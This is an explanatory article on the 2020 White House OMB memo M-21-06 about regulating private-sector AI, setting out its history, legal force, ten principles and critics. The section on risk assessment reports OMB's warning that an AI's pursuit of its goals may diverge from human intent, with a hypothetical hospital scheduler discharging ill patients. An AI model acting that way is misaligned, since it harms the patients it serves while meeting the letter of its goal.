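# The 2020 White House Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications and Its Ten Principles

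## What is the guidance, and how did it come about?

The *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* is memorandum M-21-06, which Russell Vought, then director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent to US federal agencies on 17 November 2020. It sets out how agencies should approach regulation of AI built and used outside the federal government, mainly through ten principles, including public participation, risk assessment, flexibility and non-discrimination. President Donald Trump ordered the memo in February 2019, and OMB released a draft for comment in January 2020.

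Vought wrote the memo for regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates AI-powered medical devices, and the Department of Transportation, which makes rules for drones. The memo does not apply directly to companies, so its effect depends on what OMB can get regulators to do.

### The offices, and how an agency makes a rule

OMB, part of the Executive Office of the President, prepares the President's budget and oversees how agencies carry out his policies. Congress created one of OMB's branches, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), in 1980 under a law meant to reduce government paperwork. President Ronald Reagan gave OIRA a much bigger job in 1981, when he told agencies to submit their draft regulations to it for review before publishing them. According to *Federal Rulemaking*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, OIRA's position inside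 OMB adds to its influence because OMB also reviews the budget requests of the agencies whose rules OIRA reviews.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a separate White House science office, advises the President on technology and has no power to hold up a rule. OSTP handled much of the publicity for the draft guidance, which is probably why some news reports credited it with OMB's memo.

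A federal agency can make rules only where Congress has given it the power. A valid rule binds people and courts as firmly as a statute does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The Administrative Procedure Act sets the default procedure. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. The public then typically has at least 30 days to comment. The agency must review the comments and may change the proposal in response, according to an earlier edition of the overview, *Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2014). It can then publish a final rule.

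The White House also reviews rules, through a process that President Bill Clinton put into its modern form with Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993). Clinton told agencies to regulate only where the law or a compelling public need requires it. They should weigh the costs and benefits of each option, including not regulating, and choose the one with the greatest net benefit unless a statute requires another approach. Before publishing a "significant" draft rule, an agency sends OIRA the text, an explanation of why the rule is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. OIRA normally has 90 days to clear the rule, ask for changes or return it with a written explanation, and the agency may not publish the rule during the review. If OMB and the agency cannot settle a disagreement, the President decides it, or the Vice President at his request. A significant rule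 goes through this review twice, first as a proposal and then in its final form.

The best-known test of significance is an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year. A rule also counts as significant if it may seriously conflict with another agency's actions, materially change the budgetary effect of grants or benefit programmes, or raise novel legal or policy issues arising from, among other things, the President's priorities. That last test could easily cover an AI rule with a small economic effect, because Trump had made American leadership in AI a stated priority.

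The Congressional Research Service reported that OIRA reviewed 500 to 700 significant rules a year. It also cited a 2003 study by Congress's audit office, which found that OIRA had significantly affected more than a third of 85 rules. Most often, OIRA had suggested changes to the explanatory preamble, which is a milder influence than that figure might suggest.

An OMB memorandum is simpler than a rule: it is a letter from the OMB director to agency heads about how to use the discretion the law leaves them. Clinton's order expressly tasks OMB with providing such guidance, "to the extent permitted by law". Memos are numbered by fiscal year and sequence, so M-21-06 is the sixth memo of fiscal 2021. OMB does not ordinarily have to take public comments on a memo, but it took them on this one because Trump had told it to.

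### From the executive order to the final memo

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 February 2019. Most of it concerns research spending, federal data, computing resources and training. In section 6, which covers regulation, Trump gave the OMB director 180 days to issue a memo to the heads of all agencies, in coordination with the director of OSTP and the heads of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils. The memo was to inform agencies' regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI and consider ways to reduce barriers to its use. Trump also required OMB to publish a draft for comment first, to "help ensure public trust".

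The deadline for the final memo was 10 August 2019, and the 180 days allowed had to include a comment period on the draft. OMB released the draft 150 days after the deadline, on 7 January 2020, and the final memo was 465 days late, or about 15 months. The same section of the order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency, 180 days to write a plan for AI technical standards. The plan is dated 9 August 2019, one day before the deadline.

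The White House launched the draft with a publicity campaign. Michael Kratsios, the US Chief Technology Officer, briefed reporters by phone on 6 January, published an opinion article on the day of the release, and presented the principles on 8 January at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas. In *White House Issues Guidance for AI Regulation and "Non-Regulation"* (2020), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the rollout "highly orchestrated". It also noted the irony that, while officials were promoting regulatory restraint, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting exports of AI software that analyses satellite imagery.

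On the press call, Kratsios talked mostly about consistency. According to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Principles Issued by White House* (2020), he argued that companies needed to know how regulators would think about their products, and that a shared approach would also help agencies write rules at a good pace. He called the principles the first that any government had issued for regulating AI. Multichannel News' *CES 2020* (2020) reported that he hoped the European Union, which was preparing its own document, would use the American principles as a framework and avoid "preemptive" and burdensome rules.

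At CES, Kratsios warned that "if we're too heavy-handed with artificial intelligence, we end up stifling entire industries", according to Polit's *U.S. CTO Kratsios Weighs in on AI Recommendations at CES*. He was particularly worried about rules that would be out of date within a few years. He also called it critical that any federal framework be fair to the people AI affects, and he argued for public comment, saying that Washington did not have all the answers. He called the memo a "very, very big step" for the United States and beyond.

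OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), signed by OIRA's acting administrator, Dominic Mancini, followed in the Federal Register on 13 January and gave the public 60 days, until 13 March, to comment. Vought, whose name was on the draft as acting director, signed the final version as director on 17 November, eight months after the comment period closed. OMB had apparently meant to finish sooner, since a template at the back of the draft *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) refers to the coming memo as "M-20-xx", a number for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2020.

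### What the guidance covers

Both versions cover AI that people develop and deploy outside the federal government, but not the government's own use of AI. They apply to FDA rules for an AI-powered medical device, for example, but not to federal agents' use of facial recognition. Despite its title, the guidance also covers steps short of a binding rule, such as pilot programmes and voluntary standards.

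For a definition of AI, OMB could not use the one in Trump's order. There the term means, rather oddly, "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which is no help to an official who has to decide whether some product counts. Vought instead took a definition that Congress had written into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. Under it, AI includes:

- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when it is given data;
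- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system that its makers designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system that its makers designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that perceives, plans and acts towards a goal.

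This definition is broad enough to cover both a spam filter that learns from data and a machine with the full range of human abilities. Vought narrowed it by stating that the memo "focuses on" narrow AI, meaning systems that learn to perform specialised tasks in a particular domain by extracting information from data.

Vought's January draft set a firmer limit, excluding "strong" or "general" AI from the memo altogether and calling it "more theoretical". A system was excluded if it might be sentient or conscious, could work across many domains at or above human level, or could improve its own general cognitive abilities to human level or beyond. The November memo dropped the sentence containing this exclusion without giving a reason.

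The cut matters because, under the draft, an agency writing a rule for a highly general system could have set the ten principles aside as irrelevant. That would be difficult under the final wording, because it focuses on narrow AI without excluding other kinds and the statutory definition can cover both. But OMB gave agencies no separate advice on general or self-improving systems, except for a general warning in a technical appendix to both versions that an AI application's pursuit of its goals may diverge from what people originally intended. It is hard to tell from the text whether OMB wanted the guidance to cover general AI or simply wanted to stop having to define it.

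### How binding is it?

The law firm Mayer Brown titled its client note on the draft principles *White House Proposes Binding AI Principles For Regulators* (De, 2020). The White House had encouraged the view that the principles were binding. OSTP announced in the press release of 7 January, reprinted in *White House Proposes U.S. AI Regulatory Principles* (Wright, 2020), that agencies proposing AI rules for the private sector "will have to demonstrate" to the White House that the rules abide by the principles.

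The memo's central instruction is only that agencies, consistent with law, "should take into consideration" the ten principles. An agency that considers a principle and then decides against it, with reasons, has arguably done everything OMB asked in that instruction. "Should" is the usual verb throughout the memo, generally qualified by "to the extent permitted by law" or a similar phrase.

Some instructions use "must" instead, including the one in both versions to avoid needlessly hampering AI innovation. OMB also made a few instructions stricter between January and November. In the final text, Vought's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), agencies "must" offer ample opportunity for public participation and "must" prefer voluntary consensus standards, where the draft had "should". Statutes override even the "must" instructions, so an OMB memo cannot release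 an agency from a duty to regulate that Congress has imposed. Trump stated in Executive Order 13859 that nothing in the order impairs the authority the law gives to agencies. He also stated that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thinks an agency has ignored the principles cannot sue under the order.

OIRA's review gives the guidance its practical force. If the FDA submits a significant AI rule that disregards the principles, OIRA can ask for changes or send the rule back. However, an OIRA official who returns a rule must name the provision of Executive Order 12866 that justifies the return, and M-21-06 is not part of that order. This is probably a small obstacle in practice, because much of the memo restates what Clinton's order already asked for, including cost-benefit analysis and rules that set performance goals. The order also tells OIRA to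 check that rules fit the President's priorities.

In 2020, OIRA's review of individual rules did not cover independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Congress set up these agencies to work at some distance from the President, and Clinton had left them out of the review. When the draft guidance came out, Bloomberg Law reported that the principles would bind federal agencies but not the independent ones, which usually follow White House guidance voluntarily. A White House official told Multichannel News that the same was expected this time. There was a precedent under Obama, when the FCC's chairman indicated that his agency would follow the administration's lead on cost-benefit analysis.

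The draft did not mention independent agencies. Vought's final memo was "directed to" the heads of all executive branch departments and agencies, and it included the independent agencies by name. This did not extend OMB's authority over them. In November 2020 OMB could ask the FTC to consider the ten principles. It could also require the FTC to list its upcoming rules in the government-wide regulatory agenda and annual plan, since Clinton had included independent agencies in those, and under the paperwork law OIRA had to approve the forms and surveys the FTC used to collect information. But OMB could not hold back an FTC rule on AI on the grounds that the commissioners had ignored the memo.

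That changed in Trump's second term, when Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), amended Clinton's order so that independent agencies, too, must submit significant rules to OIRA before publication. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not bar the President from firing FTC commissioners without cause. The ruling covers only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other agencies now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An FTC commissioner who refuses to follow White House guidance on AI now faces OIRA review of the commission's significant rules and possible dismissal by the President. Neither prospect was settled when Vought addressed the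 memo to the commission in 2020.

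## What do the ten principles ask of an agency?

The memo lists the ten principles without grouping them. MeriTalk's *White House Urges Light Hand in Federal AI Regulation* quoted the White House's grouping, which put them under three goals: limiting regulatory overreach, ensuring public engagement and promoting trustworthy AI. An official writing a rule might instead group them by function. Public trust, fairness, transparency and safety are aims. Risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and flexibility concern how to weigh an AI application's risks and what kind of rule to write. Public participation, scientific integrity and coordination between agencies concern procedure.

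OMB reworded all ten principles between January and November 2020. Several changes match requests that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), a federation representing more than three million businesses, made in its comments on the draft. The Chamber may not have caused these changes, since other commenters may have wanted them too, and OMB did not adopt some of the Chamber's other requests.

### Aims: trust, fairness, transparency and safety

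Principle 1 is public trust in AI. OMB expects people to keep adopting AI only if they trust it, so it wants agencies to promote "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" applications. In the final memo, Vought added public health, safety and security to the risks that agencies should address, alongside privacy and civil liberties. He also added the argument that a rule that reduces accidents can help the industry it covers by raising public trust. He wrote that agencies may also need rules to protect people's reasonable expectations of privacy and their ability to make informed decisions. But principle 1 doesn't require agencies to take any particular step, so it would be hard to show that an agency had ignored it.

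Under Principle 7, fairness and non-discrimination, agencies should consider openly how an AI application may affect discrimination. The application may reduce discrimination that comes from human subjectivity, or it may carry real-world bias into its decisions. OMB wants agencies to look at the outcomes and compare them with those of the existing process. For example, a lending model that treats some applicants unfairly may still be fairer than the loan officers it replaces.

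OMB changed little in the fairness principle, adding only that people could use AI in ways that violate anti-discrimination statutes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had warned against extending a "disparate impact" standard, under which a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. OMB neither endorsed nor ruled out that standard, and it kept "unintended discrimination" among the things agencies should consider. It also left fairness undefined, so agencies have to choose how to measure it. That choice matters because improving an application on one measure of fairness may make it worse on another, as Google (2020) pointed out in its comments.

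Principle 8 is disclosure and transparency. The draft's only example of a disclosure was telling people when AI is in use. The final memo also describes two kinds of explanation, one that helps non-experts understand how an application works and one that helps technical experts understand how the AI reached a given decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might get a plain account of the factors the lender's model uses, while an auditor would want to trace why the model rejected that applicant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had proposed nearly the same two categories, calling them "understandability" and "interpretability".

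OMB presents the explanations as ways in which disclosure "can" increase trust, but it does not tell agencies to require them, so this is not a right to an explanation. OMB says agencies should first consider whether existing law is enough, then base any requirements on the possible harms, the state of the technology and the application's benefits. In the final memo, those harms include people exploiting the disclosed information. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had raised a similar worry, that disclosures might help malicious actors get around an AI system. The explanation for experts may not be possible. In Appendix A, the memo's technical guidance on rulemaking, OMB concedes that interpretable AI is hard to build, which can make it difficult for agencies to ensure that humans understand an application's decisions.

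Under Principle 9, safety and security, agencies should promote AI systems that are safe, secure and work as intended, and should encourage attention to safety from design through operation. They should look closely at the controls that keep information confidential, intact and available, and at how attackers might exploit an AI system's weaknesses or use AI against a regulated company. In the draft, OMB wanted agencies to consider methods for "guaranteeing" systemic resilience. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can fully guarantee a system's security, and the final memo uses "providing" instead. OMB also added an instruction to consider any national security implications of AI's unique characteristics.

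### Weighing: risk, costs and the form of a rule

Under Principle 4, risk assessment and management, an agency need not mitigate every foreseeable risk, because all activities involve tradeoffs. The agency should determine which risks are acceptable and which could lead to "unacceptable harm", or to harm whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits. An expected cost is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion accident has an expected cost of $1,000.

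OMB does not define "unacceptable harm", and its wording leaves it unclear whether this is a separate category or just harm that fails the cost-benefit test. The difference matters for rare disasters. If the category is separate, an agency could restrict an application because its worst outcome is intolerable, even though its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Otherwise, almost any disaster could be acceptable if it were unlikely enough.

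OMB also wants agencies to avoid "hazard-based" regulation where appropriate, meaning rules that respond to the harm a product could cause regardless of how likely that harm is. A surgical robot could cut an artery, which is a hazard. The risk depends on how often it would do so and how badly the patient would be hurt. Agencies should consider what happens if an AI tool succeeds as well as if it fails. A tool for guessing passwords, for example, does more harm the better it works. Agencies should also publish their risk evaluations and revisit them periodically.

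Vought made the biggest change to principle 4 by adding at the end that any assessment should compare an application's risk with the risk that would exist without it. If the application reduces that risk, "any relevant regulations presumably should permit that application". Google had asked for a comparison with "the non-use scenario", citing drones that inspect wind turbines so that people do not have to work hundreds of feet up. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked for one with a non-AI baseline. The presumption in favour of permission goes further than either request.

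The presumption can also conflict with the rest of the guidance. Suppose a self-driving system crashes slightly less often than human drivers, and a cheap backup sensor would halve its crashes. The system already lessens risk without the sensor, so under principle 4 the rules should presumably permit it. But an agency that follows Executive Order 12866 and picks the option with the greatest net benefit would require the sensor. The word "presumably" allows the agency to do so, though OMB does not explain what would overcome the presumption.

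Appendix A has more on how to match rules to risks. Agencies should take a "tiered approach", in which the degree of risk and the consequences of success and failure determine how strictly to regulate, if at all. For lower-risk applications, an agency can rely on lighter measures such as disclosure requirements or consumer education. For higher-risk ones, it should consider:

- the effect on individuals and the setting in which people will use the application;
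- whether back-up systems are necessary or available;
- what in the system's design, or in the methods for limiting its capabilities, would contain an error;
- how people would detect and fix errors and failures.

The appendix has no fixed number of tiers, no thresholds and no list of high-risk uses, so two agencies could easily put similar products in different tiers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had foreseen such wide disparities and suggested that OMB later issue guidelines defining risk, with factors such as human life, critical infrastructure and the stability of financial markets. OMB responded in the final memo with the more general advice that agencies should apply consistent frameworks to similar AI functions across sectors whenever practical.

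In the same appendix, OMB warns that an AI's pursuit of its defined goals may diverge from the original human intent. For example, a scheduling system told to shorten hospital stays might discharge patients who are still ill. OMB lists privacy, civil rights, security and safety among the things that could suffer. It reasons that delegating decisions to other people has always carried some of the same risks, so existing ways of handling risk remain relevant. In November, however, Vought added that the kind of AI and the way it works in decision-making may place new demands on those methods. OMB did not propose a test for divergence. The closest it came was its advice on back-up systems, limits on capabilities and ways of detecting errors in high-risk applications, all of which would help if a system pursued the wrong goal.

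Under Principle 5, benefits and costs, an agency should compare the full costs and benefits to society of an AI application, including who gains and who loses, with those of the system it would complement or replace. The agency should also consider whether AI would change the type of errors made, and how much risk people tolerate in other existing systems. If there is nothing to compare the AI with, the agency should estimate the costs of not using it. OMB singles out liability as difficult because existing law may not make clear who is responsible for a decision made by AI. An agency should therefore also weigh the costs and benefits of any method of holding someone accountable.

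OMB reasonably assumes that companies would not invest heavily in AI unless it had significant economic potential, but a product can be profitable for its maker and still harm other people. OMB is more careful in Appendix A, where it says agencies should express costs and benefits in physical units, such as accidents avoided, as well as in money, and should describe in words whatever they cannot quantify. Where relevant, they should also evaluate effects on equity, human dignity, privacy and personal freedom.

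Under Principle 6, flexibility, OMB prefers performance-based rules, which set the result a product must achieve, to design-based ones. A design-based rule might require every self-driving car to carry a particular sensor, whereas a performance-based rule might require the car to stop for a pedestrian within a certain distance. OMB expects AI to change so quickly that rules prescribing technical specifications will in most cases be "impractical and ineffective". Clinton stated the same preference in his order, and President Barack Obama repeated it in Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011).

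A performance-based rule works only if somebody can measure the performance. That is harder for AI than for something like car exhaust, because the worst AI failures may be too rare to show up in a test. OMB calls targeted "conformity assessment" essential to the approach. The term covers procedures, such as testing and certification, that check whether a product meets requirements. OMB also wants agencies to ensure that American rules do not disadvantage American companies abroad.

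In the draft, OMB wanted rules to "adapt to rapid changes" in AI. In the final memo, it instead calls for approaches that are "technology neutral" and that impose no mandates that would harm innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked for technology neutrality because technology keeps evolving. OMB does not define the term, which usually means that a rule should not favour one technique over another. An agency could read it more broadly and hold AI to the same standard as the people it replaces.

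### An invented example: screening for a disease

Suppose the FDA is deciding whether its rules should let an AI system replace doctors in reading medical scans. The numbers here are invented. Of 100,000 people screened, 1,000 are ill.

| | Doctors | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill people found | 900 | 930 |
| Ill people missed | 100 | 70 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 15% | 10% |

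Principles 4 and 5 determine how the FDA should weigh the AI's 70 missed cases. The FDA should not reject the AI merely because it misses 70 ill people, since the doctors miss 100, but it should not approve the AI merely because it misses fewer. Under principle 5, the FDA should ask whether the AI changes the type of error. It does here, with 30 fewer misses and 3,000 more false alarms.

The AI produces 100 extra false alarms for each extra ill person it finds. Counting only these errors, it is better only if a miss does more than 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If each false alarm leads to a $500 second scan, the extra false alarms cost $1.5 million, or $50,000 for each extra ill person found, and finding that person must be worth more than that. This is likely for a fast-growing cancer, but less so for a mild condition that doctors would catch a year later anyway. If each false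 alarm leads to a $5,000 biopsy instead, finding an ill person must be worth more than $500,000. OMB gives the FDA a method for this calculation but does not specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

The presumption in principle 4 does not help either. The AI lowers the risk of a missed illness but raises the risk of needless treatment. To know whether it lowers risk overall, the FDA would first have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed illness, which is the question it was trying to answer.

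Under Principle 6, the FDA could set limits on both misses and false alarms and leave the design to the maker. Many screening systems give each scan a score and raise an alarm above a threshold that the maker can adjust. If the maker raised the threshold until the AI produced only 5,000 false alarms, and it still missed fewer than 100 ill people, it would beat the doctors without trading more false alarms for fewer misses.

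Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 ill people belong to a minority group. The doctors miss 10% of the ill people in each group, which is 20 in the minority and 80 in the majority. The AI misses 50 in the minority and 20 in the majority. Total misses still fall from 100 to 70, but the minority's miss rate rises from 10% to 25% while the majority's falls to 2.5%.

Under Principle 7, the FDA should consider this disparity openly and compare it with the doctors' equal rates. Principle 5 also supports considering the disparity, because agencies should consider who bears the costs. Neither principle makes the disparity a reason to refuse approval, although an anti-discrimination statute might. The FDA could also approve the AI for majority patients only and leave doctors to read the other scans, which would cut total misses to 40. Business Roundtable noted in its comments that some medical applications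 properly focus on a particular group of patients. If the doctors had been missing 60 of the 200 minority patients, the AI's 50 misses would count in its favour.

### Procedure: evidence, participation and coordination

One likely cause of such a disparity is training data with too few scans from the minority group. In principle 3 of the draft, on scientific integrity and information quality, Vought told agencies to be mindful that training data "must be of sufficient quality for the intended use". The final principles don't mention the quality of training data, because OMB cut this sentence and another in principle 5 about how data quality could alter an application's risks and benefits.

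Business groups had not asked for that. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted OMB to define "sufficient quality" flexibly. Business Roundtable called it "especially important" to check that training data are fit for their purpose, and wanted the memo to cite the Information Quality Act, which covers information the government disseminates. OMB did cite the act in a footnote, but only for cases where AI helps create such information, such as an analysis supporting a new rule, so the footnote does not cover a company's training data. An agency can still ask about the data when it examines bias, but it has to think of doing so on its own.

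The rest of principle 3 concerns the agency's own evidence. Agencies should apply a high standard of quality and transparency to information that is likely to influence important policies or private decisions. When they regulate an AI application, they should set out its strengths and weaknesses, its intended outcomes, its appropriate uses and the steps taken against bias. In November, OMB added effects on competition, privacy, personal decision-making and national security to this list. It also added that an agency proposing regulation should state "a clear public policy need", a phrase the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had used in its letter.

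Under Principle 2, public participation, agencies "must" (in the draft, "should") give the public ample opportunity to provide information and take part in all stages of rulemaking. Google had asked for stronger language, and also for longer comment periods and formats such as citizen juries, but OMB did not adopt those last two requests. The duty applies only as far as is feasible and lawful, with room for emergencies and national security. It also covers only rulemaking, so it doesn't apply when an agency issues voluntary guidance on AI. In Appendix A, OMB recommends consulting people before a proposal exists, through public meetings and published requests for information. This could matter more than the change from "should" to "must", since agencies generally have to take comments on a proposed rule anyway.

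Under Principle 10, interagency coordination, agencies should share their experiences so that AI policies are consistent and predictable, while still allowing different approaches for different sectors. When OIRA designates a draft AI rule as significant, it will make sure that all interested agencies can comment. If the Department of Transportation proposed a rule on delivery drones, for example, the FCC might want to comment on the radio frequencies the drones use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had wanted the administration to build a platform for agencies to collaborate on AI. OMB relied instead on the existing review under Executive Order 12866, and the final memo has no comparable arrangement for AI measures that OIRA does not review.

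## Does the guidance lean against regulation?

The guidance leans against regulation, mainly when an agency is deciding whether to regulate at all. An agency that wants a new AI rule has to show why it needs one, why lighter measures would not work and what the rule would cost. OMB asks much less of an agency that decides not to regulate. But OMB does accept some regulation, more clearly in the final memo than in the draft.

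### The warning against overregulation

In a section on innovation before the ten principles, Vought told agencies they must avoid actions that "needlessly hamper" AI innovation and growth. They must also avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI to "an impossibly high standard". A precautionary approach restricts a technology because of possible harm before anyone has established that the harm is likely. An extreme version would keep self-driving cars off the road until their makers proved the cars would never kill anyone.

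Taken literally, the instructions against needless rules and impossibly high standards rule out very little, because no regulator thinks its own rules are needless or impossible to meet. An agency could still require a self-driving car to match a careful human driver before anyone sells it, which is a precaution but not an impossible standard. The guidance leans against regulation because Vought did not also tell agencies that they must avoid needlessly exposing people to harm, or that they must not wait for an impossibly high standard of proof before acting.

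In November, Vought added a sentence to the January draft saying that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations that address specific and identifiable risks" could help American companies stay competitive. He also wrote that forgoing new regulation may be appropriate "in some cases", a limit the draft lacked. But the sentence that accepts narrow rules also contains a new argument against precaution, that it could undermine America's lead in AI. The case for narrow rules is based on competitiveness rather than on protecting people. FedScoop's *'Avoid a precautionary approach' when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies* put the warning in its headline, and busy officials may well have read the memo the same way.

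### The test before regulating

Agencies should consider new regulation "only after they have decided" that federal regulation is necessary. This is circular if read strictly, since an agency can hardly decide that it needs a rule without considering one. OMB probably meant that officials should establish the need before they design the rule, which is the order in Appendix A. Suppose the Department of Transportation is worried about AI-guided delivery drones falling on people. It would go through these steps:

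1. Identify the problem and check whether existing federal, state or local rules, or private parties, already deal with it. Insurers, for example, might refuse to cover unsafe drones.
2. Explain why federal action is needed. The reason may be a market failure (bystanders bear a risk that the drone company does not pay for), or another aim such as protecting privacy or preventing discrimination.
3. Identify the options, which might include voluntary guidance, a limit on crashes per flight hour and a ban on flying over crowds.
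4. Estimate the costs and benefits of each option.

Most of this was standard practice under Executive Order 12866. In Business Roundtable's summary of that order, an agency should regulate only if there is a compelling need for the government to intervene and nothing less intrusive than a rule could meet that need. The group wanted OMB to make the decision whether to regulate more central to the memo.

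OMB's advice on reviewing old rules is more one-sided. It quotes Obama's Executive Order 13563, which tells agencies to look for rules that are "insufficient" as well as those that are too burdensome, and to expand rules where experience supports it. But Vought then described the review only as a way to find and remove barriers to beneficial AI, through "deregulatory actions". An agency that followed Obama's full instruction might instead find gaps, such as device rules that were not written for software that keeps learning after approval.

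In November, OMB also told agencies to set up ways for companies to ask how existing rules apply to AI. This could help a small company for which a wrong guess would be too expensive. OMB did not ask agencies to set up a similar channel for people who think an AI system has harmed them.

### Alternatives to a rule

An agency may find that existing rules are sufficient, or that a new rule's benefits would not justify its costs. It can then do nothing or choose a non-regulatory approach. The final memo describes four:

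- **Sector-specific guidance or frameworks.** The agency publishes a policy statement, a testing framework or a playbook written with industry.
- **Pilot programmes and experiments.** The agency waives a rule for a company, or promises not to penalise it under certain conditions, and may collect data on what happens.
- **Voluntary consensus standards.** Companies and other interested parties agree on technical standards. Agencies should also consider relying on private testing and certification before they propose a rule.
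- **Voluntary frameworks.** The agency promotes or develops datasets, tools and guidelines, such as a framework for managing risk. OMB added this approach in November.

The guidance's preference for consensus standards partly reflects a legal duty. A 1995 statute requires agencies to use such standards instead of the government's own unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, defended these approaches as "soft law" in its comment on the draft, *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020). It argued mainly that technology often changes faster than agencies can write rules, and that an agency can revise guidance more quickly than a regulation. It also acknowledged the concern that officials could use soft law to expand their power without proper accountability. For people worried about AI, the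 more obvious weakness is that a company can usually ignore a voluntary standard.

OMB added two safeguards in November. Any waiver or exemption should be consistent with the memo's principles, so an agency that suspends a rule for a pilot should still consider safety and discrimination. Agencies that rely on private standards or work with industry "must ensure" that they do not help entrench established companies or keep new ones out.

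### State laws

OMB was also concerned about regulation by the states. Agencies must consider how a federal rule would affect what state and local governments do. Vought writes that in some circumstances they may use their authority against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws that prevent the emergence of a national market". If a uniform national standard is not essential, agencies should consider not regulating.

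The memo itself cannot override state law. A federal agency usually has to make a rule to do that, which gives an agency that dislikes state regulation a reason to regulate. If 20 states set different safety tests for self-driving trucks, the Department of Transportation might replace them with one national test. The result could still be less regulation overall if the national test were weaker than most of the state ones.

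The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the passage, warning that a patchwork of state laws would discourage innovation and confuse consumers. It thought overriding state law might be inappropriate only in some industries that states already regulate thoroughly. Business Roundtable valued states as places to test policies, but thought AI offered less room for this because people, data and devices constantly cross state borders. American Action Forum was more favourable to state experiments, citing state programmes that let companies try out financial technology and self-driving cars. It argued that other governments can learn from such policies when their effects stay within one state.

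The Chamber had asked OMB to clarify when a national standard is "essential", but OMB did not, and left the passage almost unchanged. Agencies therefore have to decide whether differences between states are a useful experiment or an obstacle to a national market.

### Objections from rights groups and Harvard

Journalists and lawyers disagreed about how far the guidance leaned against regulation. Knight (2020) wrote in Wired's *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI* that the principles might deter regulation just when many people thought it was increasingly necessary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) concluded that the final version reaffirmed the administration's "light-touch" framework. But Brookings' *New White House AI principles reach beyond economic and security considerations* noted that the draft also called for public engagement, non-discrimination and transparency, and the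 law firm Wiley's *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* pointed out that even the final guidance identified areas where more regulation might follow.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2020) wanted stronger protections. It asked OMB to cover the government's own use of AI, prohibit secret profiling and unitary scoring, and require transparency in automated decisions about people. Secret profiling means compiling files on people without their knowledge. Unitary scoring means giving each person a single general-purpose score, which officials could use for anything from benefits to policing. EPIC also urged OMB to base its policy on the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which more than 250 experts and 60 organisations had endorsed, according to EPIC's *AI and Human Rights*.

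OMB had a good reason to leave out government use, since Trump had asked for a memo on regulation. His separate order of December 2020 set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to publish inventories of it. But as EPIC pointed out, that order did not apply to defence and national security systems or to "common commercial products".

The requested bans are harder to assess. OMB could not have banned secret profiling with a memo to agencies, but it could have named it as an example of the "unacceptable harm" that principle 4 does not define. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed a law that listed unacceptable uses of AI, including general social scoring, but EPIC thought its bans were too limited.

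Amnesty International (2020) objected to the memo's priorities, arguing that human rights "must never be compromised" and that agencies should put them first when deciding whether and how to regulate. It wanted every risk assessment to include a human rights impact assessment, and people affected by AI to have an explicit right to a remedy. It also called for regular audits and a way to appeal automated decisions.

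The disagreement is over whether a large enough benefit can outweigh a right. Suppose a hiring tool saves employers $50 million a year and wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants with disabilities. If those are the only effects counted, the tool passes a cost-benefit test when the average harm to a rejected applicant is valued at less than $50,000. In Amnesty's view, each of those applicants should be able to challenge the decision and get a remedy, however much the employers save.

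The best reply is that OMB did not leave rights entirely to such calculations. It lists human rights and civil liberties among the values agencies should protect, and it tells agencies to describe effects they cannot value in dollars. It also cannot suspend anti-discrimination law, so the applicants might still have a legal claim. But a claim is of little use to someone who never learns why the employer rejected her, and Amnesty International argued that opaque AI systems keep people from learning this.

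Some of Amnesty's strongest evidence concerns government uses of AI, which the memo does not cover. Amnesty cited researchers at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who copied a predictive policing program and ran it on crime data from Oakland, California. The data recorded more crime in areas with more black residents, so the program sent more officers there. They made more arrests, which led the program to predict still more crime in those areas. The study is good evidence that biased data can reinforce itself, which could also happen in a private product. But it supports EPIC's request to cover government use more directly than it supports changing the rules for companies.

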